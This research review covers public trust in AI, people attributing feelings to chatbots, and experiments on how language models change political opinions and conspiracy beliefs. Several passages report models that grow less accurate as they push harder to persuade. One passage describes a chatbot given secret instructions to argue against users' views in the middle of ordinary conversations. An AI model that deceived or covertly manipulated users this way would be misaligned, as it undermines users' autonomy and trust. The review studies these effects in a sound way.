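The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the broadest survey of trust. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked each person about one kind of AI, chosen at random from generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and AI in general. More than half of people were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of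 AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Australians were the least likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at 30%, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

Gillespie and her team had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Across those countries, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. They questioned different people each time, so the rise is a change in the population, and we can't tell from it which individuals changed their minds.

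People in emerging economies report both more use of AI and more trust in it, the opposite of the pattern among young Americans. Use alone can hardly explain both patterns. People in fast-growing economies may expect to gain more from new technology. Surveying people online may also exaggerate the gap, because in a poorer country it reaches only those with internet access, who are probably keener on technology than their neighbors.

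### Do people think chatbots have feelings?

Some people attribute feelings or consciousness to chatbots, but the share depends heavily on the question asked. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds rated it above the bottom of a 100-point scale. A rating of 5 would count toward that share despite expressing strong doubt, so the result does not show that two-thirds think ChatGPT is conscious. When the Sentience Institute, a research group, asked a more direct question in 2023, about one in five American adults said that some AI was already sentient.

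In Colombatto and Fleming's study, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more capable of conscious experience. Talking with it may have persuaded them, or people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may enjoy using one more. People can also use a chatbot for company without believing that it feels anything. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

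Tuning plausibly contributes to these impressions. A tuned model answers as an "I" that apologizes and sympathizes, while a base model that continues a list of requests does not seem like anyone in particular. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2025), 1,101 people talked to a chatbot that behaved in either more or less humanlike ways, and those who talked to the more humanlike version saw it as more humanlike. In a 2025 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, people who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona and 36% of the time when it did not.

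Both experiments show that conversational behavior matters, but the researchers changed the model's instructions, not its training. Tuning can also weaken the impression that a model has a mind, since developers can train it to say that it is a program without feelings. Researchers could measure the effect of tuning directly by having people talk to copies of one base model tuned on different kinds of responses.

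### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models can change opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

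A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. An earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message it had written.

The team gave a range of open base models the same tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations to isolate the effect of model size. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation made the models about 1.8 points more persuasive. The team did not test the untuned base models, so the experiment does not show how much general instruction tuning adds to persuasion, though it does measure the effects of several steps a developer can take afterward.

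| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 in the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | – |

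The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the first row probably reflects OpenAI's post-training. The second row shows the effect of having the model write at least 12 replies and sending the one that a reward model predicts will be most persuasive. This raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no statistically significant difference. As with InstructGPT, choosing among a model's own responses helped more than imitating good examples.

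The methods that increased persuasion mostly did so by getting models to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models made more mistakes when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The mistakes seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. For the most persuasive combination of methods, the team estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

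Many of the same researchers compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but models still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

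Participants' judgments of whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to how much of its information was false. People who want to resist a persuasive model therefore cannot count on noticing its errors, and its accuracy depends largely on those who train and instruct it.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Models can also move people toward better-supported beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who thought that such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

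The effect had several possible explanations. People might have trusted the model because it seemed neutral, for example, or relaxed because it was polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed such features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. In some versions they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the replies. The effect survived all of these changes and shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

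A single message also worked, which seems to conflict with the political experiments, where conversation worked better. The difference may be that this message addressed the participant's own stated reasons, whereas the 200-word political messages were the same for everyone. If so, conversation helps partly because it shows which arguments the model needs to answer.

The original experiments may also overstate the usual effect. They found effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, but Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials that found an average of 0.45. The technique can be used for harm too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

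### Suggestions while writing

A model can influence people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions for continuing their sentences from a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side. These people were more likely to argue that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey also shifted toward it.

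The posts alone are weak evidence, because a hurried participant might accept a suggestion without believing it. The survey is better evidence, although people may adjust their answers to match what they have just written. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shifts.

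The researchers chose the bias in these studies, but post-training affects which opinions a model favors, so an ordinary assistant can be biased without anyone intending it. People who use a writing assistant every day would encounter such a bias far more often than they would encounter a chatbot that argues with them about politics. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effect builds up or whether people learn to ignore the bias.

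### How long the effects last

The models' effects on political views fade substantially. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

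Even a small lasting effect is some evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for months. Effects on behavior may not last as long. In another experiment by the same team, a model raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

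The effect on conspiracy beliefs seems to last longer, perhaps because people remember that the evidence for a theory was poor, while they hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week. But the studies used different participants and measures, so this is only a guess.

### From paid experiments to ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a model instructed to persuade them. The results are estimates of the effect of such a conversation. As with access to an AI tutor, the average effect on all users also depends on how many of them have such conversations.

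Logs of real conversations can help researchers estimate how common persuasive conversations are, but not how much they change people's minds. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that these logs are more realistic than experiments but are not designed to show whether a model's output caused a change in the user.

In a field experiment, Velez and colleagues measured both how often persuasion occurred and how well it worked. After the first four weeks on their service, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

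Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, the secret persuasion would shift an estimated 1% of votes, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation about 21%.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had come across the subject in a conversation. The team then added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

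Rarity explains only part of the difference between the secret instructions and the open conversation. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard it, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention of basic income in a chat about household budgets is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject.

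Participants in the secret persuasion group were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but also lose more users.

This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, although Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created extra opportunities for persuasion. They also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The team changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade. Such training added several points in the 2025 experiments.

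Models probably have the best chance of changing political views when people bring up politics themselves, which they sometimes do. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and nearly 6% touched on politics or social issues of any kind, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If, for example, 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points on the 100-point scale, the average across all voters would move by half a point, and most of that shift would be gone within a year. An effect of that size would rarely matter unless opinion was almost evenly split and the conversations took place shortly before the vote.
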